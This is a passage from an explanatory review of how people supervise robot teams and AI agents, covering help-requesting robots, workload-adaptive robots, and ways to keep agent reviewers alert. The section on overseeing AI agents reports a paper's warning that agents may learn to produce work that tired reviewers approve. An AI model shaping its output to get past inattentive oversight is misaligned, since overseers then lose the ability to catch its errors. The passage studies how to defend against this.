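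More reliable software may also help people keep performing well over a long session. In the two-hour drone simulation, students had to confirm or change the software's recommendation about each picture. The software was right 60% of the time for one group and 86.7% for the other. On the harder task, telling enemy tanks from friendly ones, accuracy declined over time, especially in the group with less reliable software.

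### Robots that ask for help

If a robot can detect that it is in trouble, the operator doesn't have to keep checking it. After Jiang and colleagues' tunnel experiment, 25 of the 27 participants said they would help a robot that asked, and the other two had no preference. Most also preferred the robot to start the exchange. This preference looked stronger among novices, but the difference was not statistically significant.

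These answers show that people like the idea, but not that it works, because the robots in the experiment never requested help. A request could come while the operator is driving another robot through a gap, and answering it then might be worse than letting the robot wait. The operator might also give a wrong answer, like the one the Waymo car received at the school bus in Austin.

Mistakes that a robot doesn't detect are a harder problem. One example is the late mistake that few participants noticed, when the robot took a long passage it had already explored instead of a short one it had not. The robot was moving normally, so there was no obvious fault to trigger a help request. If operators get used to robots that request help, they may check less and miss more such errors. Help requests are therefore best suited to failures that a robot can detect reliably, such as a fall or a jammed track.

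### Copilot, an assistant for the supervisor

CoSTAR also built software called Copilot to manage the supervisor's own list of tasks. A colleague with a paper checklist had been telling the supervisor what to do next, but before the final, DARPA cut the number of people allowed in the staging area from ten to five. The team wanted a computer to take over the colleague's job.

Copilot starts with a chart of the tasks needed to get one robot into the course. Each task has an expected duration, an earliest start, a latest finish and a list of tasks that must come first. The software copies the chart for every robot and looks for a schedule that fits all these limits. If there isn't one, it can relax some deadlines. Getting four robots under way takes about 60 tasks. Copilot updates the schedule about every 1.5 seconds, and whenever a task runs late or the operator changes the plan.

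Many tasks run automatically. The software checks that conditions are right, carries out the task and checks the result. If something fails, it retries a few times before alerting the operator. People still do the physical work and make important decisions, such as whether a robot should enter the course.

An early version of Copilot shifted work more than it removed it. The operator no longer had to remember the tasks, but had to start most of them, do parts of them by hand and confirm they were finished. The task list also became unwieldy as the team added robots. The developers responded by automating more tasks and placing each robot's tasks beside its status on the screen.

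In the first preliminary run of the 2021 final, the team used Copilot and sent out six robots in 5 minutes 31 seconds. In its 2020 runs, without Copilot, each robot had taken more than five and a half minutes on average. The faster start gave the robots more time to explore. But the team also had a new interface and another year of experience, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement was due to Copilot. Kaufmann and colleagues did not measure workload, though they plan to.

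The prize run also exposed a weakness in the new interface, which did not show which ground the robots considered risky. When robots behaved unexpectedly, the operator went back to the old program to find out. A simpler screen is easier to use when all is well, but it can hide information the operator needs when something goes wrong. *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (2024) describes a later system, built by another team from the competition, that suggests actions to fit the situation and lets the operator adjust how much the robots do by themselves.

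### Robots that respond to workload

Copilot schedules tasks without measuring how busy the operator feels. Adaptive autonomy takes measurements of the operator and changes the machine's behaviour in response. *Online Human Workload Detection for Behavior Adaptation in Autonomous Robot Teammates* (Aygun, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach at Tufts University with pairs of people in a simulated space station.

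Each pair worked with two robots for ten minutes. They had to mark rock formations on a map and keep the station's power tubes working. When a tube was damaged, a person had to turn it off, a robot had to fix it, and a person had to turn it on again. Tubes left unrepaired for too long broke for good. Events came faster as the trial went on.

The robots estimated workload from the size of people's pupils, which grow slightly with mental effort but much more in dim light. The researchers first measured how each person's pupils responded to brightness, so the software could subtract that effect. They then set a personal threshold from a five-minute practice task. Every 30 seconds, the software checked whether either person's signal had peaked above their threshold. If so, the robots switched to a more helpful mode for the next 30 seconds.

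Normally, a robot that found damage announced only the wing of the station, then continued its patrol. In the helpful mode, it also named the tube, waited beside it and reminded people to turn it off. While waiting, it could not look for damage elsewhere. Every pair did one trial with adaptive robots and one without, and the order varied.

| Average per trial | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
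|---|---|---|
| Tubes repaired | 4.46 | 8.54 |
| Tubes permanently broken | 12.23 | 9.23 |
| Station health score | 37.08 | 47.92 |
| Rock formations marked correctly | 16.62 | 20.23 |

The differences in the first three rows were statistically significant, but the one for rock formations was not. The robots' help clearly improved repairs, but it is much less clear that measuring workload contributed, because the adaptive robots spent about 80% of their time in the helpful mode. They also gave better information in that mode, and hearing a damaged tube's number would help anyone find it sooner.

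The percentage is probably high because one peak by either person in 30 seconds was enough to trigger the helpful mode. If the two people's peaks were independent and each person had at least one in about 55% of the checks, the robots would be in that mode 80% of the time.

Aygun and colleagues argue that robots always in the helpful mode would do worse, because nobody would learn about new damage. That is plausible, but they did not test it. A fair comparison would use robots that spent 80% of the time in the helpful mode, switching into it at random. If the adaptive robots still did better, the timing of the help would explain the difference.

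Only 13 of the 24 pairs provided usable data. Technical problems ruined eight trials, and the researchers excluded three more pairs because neither person's workload ever crossed the threshold. Real teams would include such people too. If adaptation made no difference to those three pairs, including them would lower the average gain from about 4.1 repaired tubes to 3.3, which would still be worthwhile. The study doesn't report whether people felt less stressed.

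### Countermeasures for people overseeing AI agents

People who supervise software agents also face long watches and sudden decisions. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing agents gradually weakens the skills and attention that oversight needs. They also warn of a feedback loop in which agents trained on the approvals of tired reviewers may learn to produce work that tired people approve. The paper lists remedies but does not include an experiment.

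Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between tasks, or between doing a task with an agent and doing it alone, which would also keep their skills in use. Researchers have tested breaks, but in clock-watching tasks like Mackworth's. Reviewing an agent's code takes far more context, so frequent handovers could do more harm than good. Regular work without the agent is easier to schedule, though the employer loses some of the speed it bought the agent for.

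Deliberate friction means making people think before they can approve something. A reviewer might have to write down their own answer before seeing the agent's, or say what evidence would change their mind. Experiments on people who made single decisions with AI advice found that steps like these can reduce overreliance, but people tended to like the systems less. It is uncertain how long the benefit would last for someone who approves actions all day, since they could learn to type a stock answer without thinking.

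The time reviewers lose to an extra approval step depends on which actions the employer applies it to. If an agent asks for 100 approvals a day and the step adds 30 seconds to each, the reviewer loses 50 minutes. Limiting the step to the five most consequential actions reduces that to two and a half minutes, and reviewers are less likely to start doing it out of habit. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before asking for a review, so that the reviewer can judge related changes together. That should reduce interruptions, but it is unsuitable for actions that nobody can undo.

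Monitoring approval behaviour means looking for signs that a reviewer has stopped paying attention. Reviews might get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or the reviewer might disagree with the agent less often. But a reviewer may also speed up because of practice, or disagree less because the agent has improved.

Tired people don't always approve more. In the two-hour drone simulation, students became less accurate on the harder task over time, but they also confirmed the software's recommendations less often. A system that relied on a rise in approvals to detect fatigue would have missed the decline. Research on doctors who receive too many computer alerts gives the idea some support, but a tired doctor dismisses an alert, whereas a tired reviewer is more likely to let an action through. Two of the proposed signals are new in the paper: whether reviewers stop asking for more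 information when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's style changes as reviewers tire.

Planted errors give a more direct measurement, because the employer knows the right answer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of planted errors when fresh and 60% when tired, and must take a break after missing two or more out of five. A tired reviewer would be sent on a break 66% of the time, and a fresh one 8% of the time. The rule is useful but far from precise, and reviewing five planted errors may take much of an afternoon. Dissanayake and colleagues also planted defects, but they did not test whether using them to schedule breaks improves the work.

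Monitoring can also change what it measures. If managers reward long reviews, reviewers can leave the window open while they do something else. If managers use the records to decide promotions, reviewers have a reason to hide their fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge both risks. Their strongest argument for breaks, rotation and planted errors is that these don't depend on tired people judging their own fatigue.

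### Matching the remedy to the cause

A remedy for one problem may do nothing for another, and the quality of the evidence varies as much as the remedies do.

| Cause | Remedy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Stress exposure training; automatic scheduling and set-up | Moderate for training, mostly from experiments without robots. Weak for scheduling, where Kaufmann and colleagues compared one team's runs before and after several changes |
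| Overload | Fewer false alarms; quicker reviews; robots that give specific reminders | Moderate for reminders in one small simulation by Aygun and colleagues. Weak for adapting them to measured workload |
| Monotony | Complete rest of known length; alternating watches | Strong in the laboratory, including the experiments by Helton and Russell. Weak for whole shifts of real work |
| Miscalibrated trust | Watching representative runs; planted errors followed by feedback | Weak. Operators said that watching helped, and reviewers caught more defects after feedback, but no comparison group went without either |
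| Lack of practice | Rehearsals spread over time, with injected failures; regular work without the automation | Strong for practice in general. Weak for how much of it a supervisor needs |
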